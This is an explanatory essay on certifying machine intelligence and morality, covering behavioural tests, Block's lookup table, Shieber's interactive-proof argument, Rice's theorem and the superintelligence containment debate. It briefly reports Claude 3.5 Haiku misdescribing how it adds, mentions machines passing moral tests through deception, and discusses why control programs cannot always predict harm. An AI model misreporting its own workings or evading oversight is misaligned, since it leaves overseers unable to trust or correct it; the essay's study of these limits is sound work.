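# Certifying Machine Intelligence and Morality: What Behavioural Tests and Formal Verification Can Show

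## What would it mean to certify that a machine is intelligent or moral?

To certify a machine is to state that it meets some requirement, based on evidence that others can examine. Inspectors do this for lifts, boilers and aircraft. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now advise doctors and write software, and regulators, customers and researchers want comparable assurances about them, for example that a system is intelligent, harmless or moral. An examiner can ask the system questions and mark its answers. Sometimes a mathematician can prove a theorem about its program, or a researcher can trace how it arrives at an answer. Each kind of evidence has limits, some of which mathematicians have proved. Philosophers also disagree about whether good answers alone, however many, could establish intelligence or morality.

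Much of the vocabulary comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what algorithms can and cannot do.

### Two programs that add

Suppose two programs each accept a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99 and print the sum. For anything else, both print the same error message. The first program adds the units, carries a one if necessary, and adds the tens. The second looks up the answer in a table of 10,000 entries, one for each pair. The two programs give the same output for every input.

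In the theory, a *machine* is a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite list of states and an unlimited tape for memory. Programmers can in principle rewrite any ordinary program as one. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) argues that the program of any AI system can be treated in the same way, because contemporary physics gives no reason to think that a physical device could compute something a Turing machine cannot. The machine's *input-output function* pairs every possible input with the machine's output, except for any inputs on which the machine runs forever and gives no output. For a chatbot, the input must include everything that affects the reply, such as the conversation so far and the random numbers that the program draws when it picks its next word. Otherwise the same input could lead to two different outputs, and the pairing would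 not be a function.

So the two adding programs have the same input-output function but different *structure*. Structure is how a machine gets from input to output, including its program, its states, and the time and memory it uses. In a neural network, it also includes the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the internal activity they produce. If one machine computes a function, infinitely many others can too, because a programmer can always add another loop that doesn't affect the output.

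### Traits and specifications

Fox defines a *trait* as the set of machines that have some feature. "Adds correctly up to 99" is a trait, which both programs have, and so is "has ten states". Treating intelligence and morality as traits does not require a view of what they are. It assumes only that someone has defined them precisely enough that each machine either meets the definition or fails it. This is a large assumption, and Fox concedes that for morality it would mean settling some very old questions.

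A trait is *semantic* if the input-output function alone settles which machines have it. Write [M] for the set of all machines that compute the same function as machine M. A trait T is semantic when, for every machine M in T, all of [M] is in T as well:

[M] ⊆ T for every M ∈ T.

"Adds correctly up to 99" meets this condition, since any machine that computes the same function as a correct adder also adds correctly. "Contains a table of 10,000 entries" fails it, because the calculating program computes the same function without a table. Traits that fail the condition are *structural*, though Fox follows the usual terminology and calls them syntactic.

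A "semantic" trait, also called a behavioural trait, is one that depends only on a program's input-output behaviour. The term does not refer to the meaning of words or to whether a machine understands anything. Tests cannot detect every behavioural trait, because a test covers finitely many inputs and the trait may concern infinitely many. Some structural traits, however, are trivial to check for anyone who has the program.

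| Trait | Kind | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Prints 95 when given 36 and 59 | Semantic | One question |
| Adds every pair up to 99 correctly | Semantic | 10,000 questions |
| Never prints a certain password, on inputs of any length | Semantic | No finite list of questions, though one bad answer refutes it |
| Has ten states | Structural | Counting the states in the program |
| Adds by calculating, without a table | Structural | Reading the program; no number of questions will do |

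A *specification* is a requirement that somebody places on a system, and specifications divide in the same way. A *behavioural specification* sets what the system must output for each input. A *structural specification* constrains its program, resources, internal states or reasons for acting. A bank might require its lending program to give the same decision whatever an applicant's religion, which is a behavioural specification. Or it might require that the program never read the field that records religion, which is a structural one. A program that reads the field but ignores it meets the first requirement and violates the second. Fox's definition of a moral machine includes both kinds of requirement. Every output must entail a morally responsible action, and the machine must compute its outputs in a morally responsible way, for example without consuming so much energy that it devastates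 humanity.

The kind of access an examiner has is separate from the kind of trait being examined, though the two are easily confused. With *black-box access*, the examiner sees only inputs and outputs. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) uses the term this way for methods that work without the activations and representations in a network's intervening layers. *White-box access* adds the program, the weights and the internal activity. Someone who reads the ten or so lines of the calculating program and concludes that it will add every pair correctly has used white-box evidence to establish a behavioural trait.

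### Two gaps

Test results do not by themselves show how a machine works. That conclusion requires two further inferences, first from the results to the machine's whole input-output function, and then from that function to its inner workings.

An examiner can close the first gap for the two adding programs by asking all 10,000 questions. The second gap remains, because perfect scores do not show which program calculates its answers and which looks them up in a table.

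With most machines, even the first gap remains. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, about 18 million billion, would have taken more than 10,000 years at some tens of microseconds each. At a billion multiplications a second, it would take about seven months. But the now-standard 64-bit multiplication has 2¹²⁸ cases, which would take roughly 10²² years to test at that same speed. A chatbot that reads text in fragments drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 can receive 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts that are one hundred fragments long.

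In its lifetime the multiplier would perform only a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications. Dijkstra saw that it must still be able to do all of them correctly, since nobody knows beforehand which ones it will perform. Sampling can miss whole classes of critical cases, which is why he said that testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". His remark applies to mechanisms with too many inputs to test them all, and not to the small adders, where testing can show the absence of bugs. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the point to tests of whether an AI system's values are the intended ones. Passing such a test establishes conformity only along the paths that the test exercised.

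Both gaps occur in real neural networks, and researchers have studied them most closely in networks trained on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 = 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a clock with p positions has p² possible sums. A network trained on some of these sums can memorise them or come to represent the rule. Either way it fits the training examples, but only the rule gives the right answers to all the remaining sums. An examiner who tested only the training sums would see the same answers in both cases, even though the two functions are different.

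Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, retell the story of a network that seemed only to have memorised the sums it was trained on. A researcher left it training over a vacation and returned to find that its accuracy on unseen sums had risen sharply. A compact mechanism that computes the sum had replaced the memorised examples.

The second gap appears when two networks both get the sums right by different methods. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks of similar design, trained on the same task, can learn different algorithms. In one, called the Clock, each number is an angle on a circle and the network adds the angles. In the other, called the Pizza, the network finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle and works from the line through the centre that contains this midpoint. Two networks that answer all p² sums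 correctly, one by each method, have the same input-output function, at least if "output" means only the answer and not the probabilities behind it. The two methods can even coexist in a single network, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work, so there may be no single answer to how a network adds.

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are also hard to classify. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, according to Queloz and Beckmann, one pathway uses stored associations between sums and answers to estimate the total at about 92. Another uses only the final digits to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they produce 95. This method matches neither of the two programs above, though it partly resembles the table. When researchers asked the model how it got the answer,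 it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A system's account of how it works therefore needs checking like any other output.

People have different reasons for wanting to look inside a machine. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a doctor with an unusual case and a model that scores 95% on a benchmark of medical diagnosis. A model that relies on shortcuts could have the same score as one that tracks how diseases actually cause symptoms. They argue that trust in a new case would have to rest on something that persists from case to case, and that this has to be sought in the process that produces the answers. The argument seems right, but it concerns the first gap. The doctor cares about the workings because they are evidence of what the model will answer about a patient nobody has tested it on. If she had the complete function and the correct diagnoses to compare it with, she could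 do without the workings. Somebody who thinks that a look-up table cannot be intelligent, however good its answers, would still want to see inside, because they want to certify how the answers are produced.

### Testing, verification and certification

A *behavioural test* is a finite set of interactions that an examiner judges by the outputs alone. *Evaluation* is any organised assessment of a system, and can include studies of its users or inspection of its internals. *Formal verification* is the mathematical proof that a machine meets a precisely stated specification. Policy documents often use "verification" more broadly. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* distinguishes specification and validation, which define the system's purpose, from verification, which assesses whether the system works as specified. That assessment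 need not be a proof. A proof is only as useful as its specification. For example, one could prove that both adding programs never print a number above 198, but that proof would be of little use to a buyer.

Formal verification is older than the term "artificial intelligence". On 24 June 1949, at the conference that inaugurated the EDSAC computer in Cambridge, Alan Turing presented a three-page paper, *Checking a large routine*. Wiedijk's *A large routine* credits it with the main concepts still used in program verification. Turing's example was a program that computes the factorial n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) using only additions. In Filliâtre's modern version, *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, the program keeps a counter r and a running result u, which start at 0 and 1. The proof shows that u = r! at the start of every round of the main loop. This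 is true at first because 0! = 1. Each round multiplies u by r + 1, through repeated addition, and then raises r by one, so if u = r! before the round, it also holds afterward. The loop must end because n − r shrinks with every round. It ends when r = n, and then u = n!.

The argument covers every n without running the program, though it assumes that the hardware works and that the numbers never outgrow the memory. It crosses the first gap by reasoning from the program text. Dijkstra later recommended this approach in general, saying that if a convincing demonstration is impossible while a mechanism remains a black box, we should stop treating it as one. Testing still has a place. In his lecture *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra describes using a mechanism's structure to argue that if a few cases work, all the others must, so only those few need testing.

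In 1949, Turing reasoned only from the text of the factorial program to construct his proof. The next year he proposed his better-known test, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a human being using only their typed replies.

Three further terms are useful for describing how machines are checked. A trait is *decidable* if one algorithm can correctly tell, for every machine, whether the machine has it. A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a machine that lacks the trait, and *complete* if it never refuses one that has it. Suppose the trait is adding correctly up to 99. A verifier that accepts only programs made up of a full and accurate table of answers is sound but incomplete, because it rejects a program that calculates the sums correctly. A verifier that accepts any program with the right answers to a hundred chosen sums is complete but unsound, because the program could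 get another sum wrong. Rice's theorem shows that, for any semantic trait that some machines have and others lack, no verifier can be sound, complete and certain to reach an answer for every possible program. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) applies the theorem to promises to verify that AI behaviour is "aligned".

Certification comes after all of this, when somebody vouches for the result. BSI, the British standards body, lists testing, inspection, validation, verification and certification as separate functions in assessing products and services. The international standard behind that list, ISO/IEC 17000:2020, defines attestation as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that specified requirements have been shown to be fulfilled. Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure association, reproduces this definition on its glossary page *Attestation*, with a note that such a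 statement is not in itself a legal guarantee. Its page *Certification* defines certification as attestation by a third party.

For AI, it helps to use "certificate" a little more broadly, to mean any claim that a named system has a trait, with the claim's scope and evidence stated. A developer's own claim can then count. "This chatbot is moral" does not qualify, because it gives no scope or evidence and does not define "moral". "This version answered 9,500 of these 10,000 questions correctly" is a good certificate, though most people want to know far more than that. European rules for general-purpose AI already call for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to a model, and how much access is appropriate depends on the trait being certified. For intelligence and morality, the first step is to decide whether the trait is semantic or structural.

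## Are intelligence and morality matters of behaviour or of inner workings?

An examiner who somehow knew a machine's whole input-output function would still need to look inside to judge its intelligence if intelligence is a structural trait, but not if it is a semantic one. The same distinction applies to morality.

### Judging by conversation

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test of whether a judge who exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine can reliably tell which is which. The machine passes if the judge cannot. Turing did not want to answer the original question by studying how people commonly use the words "machine" and "think", which he likened to taking a Gallup poll. He predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five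 minutes of questioning.

Turing took passing his test to be sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, since a machine might think so differently from people that any judge would recognise it as a machine. A pass could therefore support a certificate of intelligence, but a failure would not show that the machine lacks intelligence.

Philosophers have long argued about whether passing the Turing test is enough to show that a machine is intelligent. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) illustrates the two views. Those who reject the test think of intelligence as being like a bad cold. Someone can cough and stay in bed without having a cold, because what makes a person ill is the germ. Those who accept the test think intelligence is more like fluency in Italian. It would be silly to say that someone who has just talked to you for an hour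 in perfect Italian was only faking fluency.

The best-known argument for a "germ" is in Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle imagines himself locked in a room with English instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the instructions to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. A computer following the same instructions would have nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. Critics reply that the whole system of man, instructions and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the instructions, do everything in his head and still not understand a word.

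If Searle is right, reading a machine's program would not help an examiner decide whether it understands. He thought that understanding depends on a device's physical causal powers, as it does in a brain, so two devices could run the same program and only one of them understand. Understanding would then be neither semantic nor structural in the sense used here, since both terms apply to sets of Turing machines. Shieber calls Searle's premise an article of faith, too vague to argue against. He gives more weight to an argument that assumes much less.

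### Block's stored conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it.

1. Take the behavioural view in its strongest form. Intelligence is the *capacity* to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks whatever. (Block prefers "capacity" to "disposition" because someone who is paralysed, or who is pretending to be stupid, is still intelligent.)
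2. There are only finitely many strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour. Some of these strings are conversations in which one party's remarks are all sensible. A large and clever team with a very large grant could in principle list them all, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say at each point.
3. A machine stores the list. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It carries on like this for the hour.
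4. The machine replies sensibly whatever the judge types, so it has the capacity, and the behavioural view counts it as intelligent.
5. But all it does is look things up. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". The capacity is therefore not sufficient for intelligence.

In a second version, the machine stores a single reply to each remark in a branching tree, which is like the adding table but vastly larger. Suppose an intelligent program converses for an hour and then stops, and the tree holds exactly the replies the program would give. The program and the machine with the tree have the same input-output function. If only one of them is intelligent, then intelligence depends on internal structure.

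Block does not require a machine to think as we do. If we met Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals, he says, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their psychology differed from ours. His argument rules out only one kind of processing, the look-up table. He says the table lacks a certain "richness", but admits that he can't say much about what that is. An inspector trying to certify intelligence could therefore check that a machine is not a look-up table, but Block does not specify what structure the inspector should find instead.

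The table may seem stupid only because we know where its answers came from. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that a fair version of the example must exclude tables that sentient beings produced by acting out replies to every possible input, which is roughly how Block's team produces its table. But Block adds in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, since its processing would be just as elementary. It is harder to have a confident intuition about that case. Another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, holds that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If so, the table's behaviour would never quite match an intelligent speaker's, and the two would not differ only in their inner workings.

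Daniel Dennett suggested repairing the behavioural view by defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without a combinatorial explosion, the runaway growth that makes the table so large. Block answers that Dennett has then conceded the point, because this definition places a condition on how the machine works.

### Could the table exist?

Block accepts that the table would be enormous. He considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. A hundred such sentences would fill an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. His main reply is that the machine need only be logically possible, because the behavioural view is a claim about what intelligence *is*.

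Shieber concedes this. But someone certifying a machine would be satisfied to know that the physical object in front of them is not a lookup table, and Shieber argues that a conversation can show this with a tiny chance of error. He borrows the idea of an *interactive proof*, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in 1985. Suppose Peter claims that two large networks of points and lines differ in more than how their points are labelled. Victoria cannot check this directly in any reasonable time, so she secretly picks one of the two, relabels its points at random and asks Peter which one it came from. Peter can work out the answer if his claim is true. Otherwise he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right k times in a row is 1 in 2ᵏ.

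Shieber treats the Turing test as an analogous procedure and uses it to establish two things. The first is a general capacity to reply sensibly. If a machine can reply sensibly to fewer than half of all possible sequences of remarks, the probability that it does so for more than three quarters of k randomly chosen sequences is below e^(−k/16). That is about 1 in 500 for a hundred sequences and about 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand. The formula assumes that the judge draws sequences uniformly and independently from all the possible ones, which no human judge does. Shieber points out that a judge who chooses new questions based on earlier answers may do better than chance sampling. A judge who keeps to familiar topics could also do much worse.

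The second is that the machine has not memorised its replies. The number of possible conversations doubles with each additional bit of information in them, so a table covering all conversations of n bits needs roughly 2ⁿ entries. A store of S bits therefore runs out when n is about log₂ S. Shieber sets S to more than the whole universe could hold:

- Physics suggests that nothing could store a bit in a region smaller than about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. This allows 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre.
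- Given the time since the big bang, the part of the universe that could affect any one place is smaller than 10⁷⁹ cubic metres.
- The product is 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which Shieber rounds up to 10²⁰⁰.
- The logarithm of 10²⁰⁰ to base 2 is about 670.
- English carries roughly one bit per character, so 670 bits is about 670 characters, or 140 words. At 200 words a minute, that is less than a minute of talk.

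The length of conversation a table can cover grows only with the logarithm of its storage, so even a huge increase in storage changes the result little. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the table would still run out after 800 words, in under five minutes. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber adds that a larger store holds more replies but takes longer to send them to the judge. This trade-off limits the machine to about 27 seconds, however large the universe is. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a terabit in every cubic centimetre would last 5.6 seconds.

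The same formula applies to a chatbot. A trillion weights of 16 bits each come to 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, enough to store a complete table of conversations about nine words long. Chatbots can talk sensibly for an hour about anything a judge likes, so they are not looking up their replies in a complete table.

They could still be doing something else that falls short of intelligence. Block suggests combining a smaller tree with conversational tricks like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. He also describes a robot that uses a theory of your psychology to work out what you would say, and he doubts that it would be thinking. He later told Shieber that this went too far. Shieber claims to have refuted only the argument from the table, and allows that another argument against the test might succeed.

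His analogy also matters for certification, because an interactive proof convinces only the person who asks the questions. Anyone could make up a transcript of a sensible conversation, and a judge who keeps to topics the machine handles well will produce an impressive demonstration that proves nothing. The test fails too if the machine can pass the questions on. Block describes a man who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Readers of a Turing-test certificate would therefore need either to question the machine themselves or to trust whoever chose the questions and kept the machine isolated.

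### Doing right and having the right reasons

Block observes that a perfect actor could pretend to be in pain, but that it is hard to see how an unintelligent thing could perfectly pretend to be intelligent. Except for a machine that takes its replies from a lookup table, pretending that well requires intelligence. Morality seems more like pain in this respect, because an intelligent and wholly unscrupulous person can pretend to be good. An hour of good conversation is therefore much better evidence of intelligence than of morality.

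Moral philosophers have long distinguished doing the right thing from doing it for the right reasons. Kant's example is a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because honesty is good for business. His conduct is right, but Kant thought it had no moral worth. One worry about the shopkeeper is that he might cheat a customer if he were sure of getting away with it. That worry is about his conduct, in a situation that has not yet come up, and his complete input-output function would settle it. A second worry would remain even if he never cheated anyone under any circumstances, because his reasons would still be selfish. (Whether his complete behaviour would reveal those reasons is a separate question.)

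In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral Turing test, in which the judge talks to a person and a machine only about morality. Because this test rewards eloquence, they also considered a version in which judges read descriptions of what each did and decide which acted less morally. *Artefactual ethics as opportunity for rethinking "natural" ethics* concluded that no existing artefact could meet their standard. Language models have changed this, at least for moral talk. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told the university's news service that many ordinary people now prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of humans, including the *New York Times* ethics columnist (UAB Reporter, 2026).

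Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, reject the test because it rests on imitation. They argue that a machine could pass through deception, or despite reasoning poorly or behaving worse than we have a right to expect. They would rather designers build transparent systems that explicitly represent the norms behind their decisions, so that others can verify them. This suits a robot whose designers wrote down its norms, and researchers have verified some simple ethical robots of this kind. It is harder to apply to a language model, which acquires whatever norms it has through training and does not store them as a list.

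In a 2026 *Nature* paper on how to test language models, Haas, May and others at Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish *moral performance* from *moral competence*. Performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Most existing tests measure performance. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations and found that they mainly check whether a model's verdicts match human ones.

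*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists three obstacles to testing for competence. The first is the *facsimile problem*. A model may be reasoning about a moral problem, or it may be reproducing patterns from its training data, which probably include the standard dilemmas and commentary on them. According to UAB Reporter, Haas and colleagues recommend questions that no model has seen, such as one in which artificial insemination makes a father his own half-brother. The second is that many considerations affect the answer to a moral question, while others are irrelevant. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Testers should therefore vary the relevant and irrelevant details separately to see which change the answer. They should also vary the wording, because models have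 given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

The third obstacle is pluralism. Moral norms differ between cultures, and a model can answer from several incompatible standpoints. Better questions won't remove this difficulty, and Haas and colleagues suggest a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures. *Governing AI through character* describes a related danger called moral compression. When a developer reduces many people's moral disagreements to a single score or label, it also decides which disagreements still count. A certificate that said only "moral" would compress disagreements in this way.

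The recommended tests for competence are all behavioural. The tester changes the question and compares the answers. Such tests could detect a pattern in the input-output function, in which the answers change with the relevant facts and with nothing else. If moral competence is just that pattern, it is a semantic trait, and a large enough table of a good person's answers would have it. But if the machine must actually weigh the relevant facts, competence is a structural trait, and the table would lack it. The phrase "on the basis of" can be read either way. Shieber's calculation makes the table irrelevant in practice, but it does not rule out a machine that works out what its questioner would like to hear.

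The results of such tests are mixed. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, found that several models were worse than people at picking out the morally important features of a case from irrelevant details. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the pessimists have overstated their case. They re-examined MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers listed the points a good analysis should cover. On a sample of a hundred cases, essays by three leading models earned 68 to 72% of the available credit. These essays understated what the models knew, because when the same models were asked to write lists, as the philosophers had, they captured 84 to 89% of the philosophers' points.

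It is less clear that the lists show good judgement. A model with only three billion parameters captured 81%, though its essays scored 54%. Either very small models are nearly as good at moral reasoning as the best ones, or listing considerations mostly takes knowledge. Zhu and Lazar treat organising the considerations into a reasonable answer as a further ability. May doubts that any current system is morally competent but thinks future ones might be.

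### What each view is good for

There is a strong case that only conduct matters for safety. A pedestrian hit by a car is injured just as badly however sound the process behind the car's decision was. As Block reads him, the philosopher Michael Dummett held a similar view about language, on which inner processing matters only so far as it affects what a speaker does or would do. On this view, a safety certificate for a delivery robot should cover the robot's behaviour in every situation it may meet, and need not mention its motives. "Behaviour" must include the time a machine takes, which the input-output function leaves out and which Fox argues is essential to both intelligence and morality.

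People who hold this view can still want to know a machine's reasons as evidence of how it will behave. Haas and colleagues recommend testing for competence partly because it "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". Zhu and Lazar similarly argue that AI systems can operate safely in open-ended environments only if they can recognise and respond to moral reasons. In both arguments, competence matters because it makes good conduct likely. If engineers can ensure that conduct another way, such as by limiting the robot to walking pace, the safety argument for certifying its reasons largely disappears.

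For other purposes, the reasons behind a decision matter in themselves. Suppose a hospital uses a model to help allocate organs for transplant, one of the uses that worry Haas and colleagues. A patient it turns down can fairly ask whether the decision was based on medical need, and saying that a decision made on other grounds would have come out the same does not answer the question. The hospital needs a structural certificate as well as a behavioural one. So does anyone deciding whether a machine deserves blame for a harm or credit for a discovery. They need to know how the machine produced its answers if Block is right, and even a complete reading of its program would not be enough if Searle is right.

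## Can an algorithm decide how an arbitrary machine will behave?

Certifiers would like a program that can read any delivery robot's software and report whether the robot will ever do harm. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no such program can be right about every machine. AI researchers have since drawn sweeping conclusions from his theorem, some of which do not follow from it.

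### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. In 1936 Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt on that input.

Suppose somebody had such an algorithm, called Halts. A programmer could use it to write a program D, which takes the text of any program and runs Halts to check whether that program would halt when given its own text. D then loops forever if Halts outputs yes and stops if Halts outputs no. When D runs on its own text, it therefore loops if Halts predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halts predicts that it will loop. Halts is wrong in both cases, so no such algorithm can exist.

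Running the program can show that it stops but not that it runs forever, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

### Rice's theorem

Call a trait *non-trivial* if some machines have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem is that every non-trivial semantic trait is undecidable.

Take the trait "never outputs a harmful string", and suppose for simplicity that only one string counts as harmful. Imagine a verifier that reads the text of any program and always reports correctly whether the program has this trait. Anyone who owned it could solve the halting problem:

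1. Pick any program A and any input I. The aim is to find out whether A halts on I.
2. Write a new program B. Whatever input B receives, it runs A on I and discards anything A prints. If that run ever ends, B prints the harmful string.
3. If A halts on I, then B prints the harmful string on every input. If A runs forever, B never prints anything.
4. So B is harmless exactly when A never halts on I.
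5. Give the text of B to the verifier. If it reports "harmless", A never halts on I. If it reports "harmful", A halts.

This would work for every A and I, but Turing proved that no method can, so the verifier cannot exist. B takes a few lines of code to write, and nobody has to run it.

The general proof has the same form. Let T be any non-trivial semantic trait, and suppose first that a machine that never halts on any input lacks T. Because T is non-trivial, some other machine G has it. Let B run A on I and then run G on its own input. If A halts on I, B computes the same function as G, so B has T. If A runs forever, B never halts on any input, so B lacks T. A verifier for T could therefore be used to decide whether A halts on I. If a machine that never halts has T, the same argument works with a G that lacks T and with the verifier's answers reversed.

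The proof works only for semantic traits, which depend solely on a program's input-output function. B contains extra code and takes longer to run than G, so other traits may not carry over from G to B.

White-box access does not remove the limit, because the imagined verifier already has B's complete program and can work out B's internal activity on any input. B's program fully determines whether B is harmless, but there is no method that finds the answer for every program. Using an AI system as the verifier would not help either, because it is also a program.

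### Confirming and refuting

Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that always answers. A weaker verifier might answer only when the answer is yes. An algorithm *confirms* a trait if it eventually reports the trait in every machine that has it and never reports it in a machine that lacks it. When a machine lacks the trait, the algorithm may run forever.

The Rice-Shapiro theorem, which extends Rice's result, describes the semantic traits that an algorithm can confirm. If a machine has such a trait, some finite set of its input-output pairs guarantees it, so any other machine with those pairs has the trait too.

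Capabilities can meet this condition. Suppose the trait is that the machine produces a correct, computer-checkable proof of Pythagoras's theorem on at least one prompt. An algorithm can search for such a prompt by running the machine for one step on the first possible prompt, then two steps on each of the first two, then three steps on each of the first three, and so on. This way, a prompt on which the machine runs forever does not hold up the others. If the machine can produce a proof, the search will find it, though nobody can say in advance how long it will take.

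Harmlessness does not meet the condition, because however many harmless answers a machine has given, another machine could give the same answers and then print the harmful string on the next input. A shorter argument starts from the search just described, which can confirm that a machine is harmful. If a second algorithm could confirm that a machine is harmless, an inspector could run the two side by side, and one of them would always report eventually. Together they would form the verifier that Rice ruled out.

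For some traits, such as answering every possible question, no algorithm can confirm the trait in every machine that has it, and none can rule it out in every machine that lacks it. A machine that has answered finitely many questions may fail to answer another, and a machine that has not yet answered a question may still do so.

| Trait | Can one algorithm confirm it? | Can one algorithm refute it? |
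|---|---|---|
| Answers one particular question correctly | Yes | No |
| Outputs a harmful string on some input | Yes | No |
| Never outputs a harmful string | No | Yes |
| Answers every possible question | No | No |
| Adds every pair of whole numbers correctly | No | No |

The answers in the table are about arbitrary machines, but a verifier can still certify some harmless ones. For example, it could pass only programs that have no instruction for printing anything except "OK". This verifier would be sound and would pass infinitely many programs, but it would reject nearly every useful one. Adding rules would let more programs through, but any finite set of rules will leave out some safe programs (*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, 2026).

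*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* also considers an inspector with an oracle for the halting problem, an imaginary device that always correctly determines whether a program halts. The inspector could decide whether a machine is harmless by writing a program that searches for a harmful output and using the oracle to determine whether the search ever ends. But Turing's argument also shows that the oracle cannot solve the halting problem for machines that contain such an oracle.

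Because of this asymmetry, a developer can show that a model is able to do something with one successful demonstration, which others can repeat. But the claim that no prompt will ever get instructions for a weapon out of the model covers every input. Unless the inputs are few enough to try them all, the developer would need a proof about that model to establish the claim.

### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

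The best-known application to AI concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the most gifted humans. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) imagine a control program that oversees such a machine. Before the machine's program R acts on data D about the world, a function Harm(R, D) predicts whether this would harm people. If so, the control program blocks the action.

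Their proof that Harm cannot always be right uses a program called HaltHarm, which works like program B above. HaltHarm runs a Turing machine T on an input I and then calls HarmHumans(), a procedure that injures people, so it does harm exactly when T halts on I. Here the verifier has to predict only a single run on a known input, but the problem is still undecidable.

This shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will cause harm. To apply the result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that its program can simulate any Turing machine on any input, and that its programming language includes HarmHumans(). They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem. They add that we may not even know when a superintelligent machine has arrived, because Rice's theorem makes "displays superintelligence" undecidable. But Rice's theorem covers only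 non-trivial semantic properties, and Fox criticises them for stating it for all non-trivial properties. Having ten states, for example, is a non-trivial property that anyone with the program can check. Their conclusion about superintelligence therefore needs a further argument that superintelligence is a semantic property.

Some popular accounts took the paper to mean that nobody could ever design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, points out that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

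The reply is correct about what undecidability means. For any single machine, either a program that always prints "harmless" or a program that always prints "harmful" gives the right answer. We may not know which, but we could find out from a proof about that machine. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) is pessimistic about general guarantees and cites Alfonseca's paper in support. Großmann too describes the computational limits on verifying alignment as worst-case results, which do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

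Alfonseca and colleagues give an example of the same point. A *busy beaver* is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape, halts, and leaves at least as many marks as any other halting machine with the same number of states. No algorithm can identify the busy beavers of every size. When the paper appeared, nobody knew whether the best five-state machine on record was a busy beaver, because about forty others might still have halted. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The general problem remains undecidable, so, as the paper explains, methods have to become more complex without limit as the machines grow.

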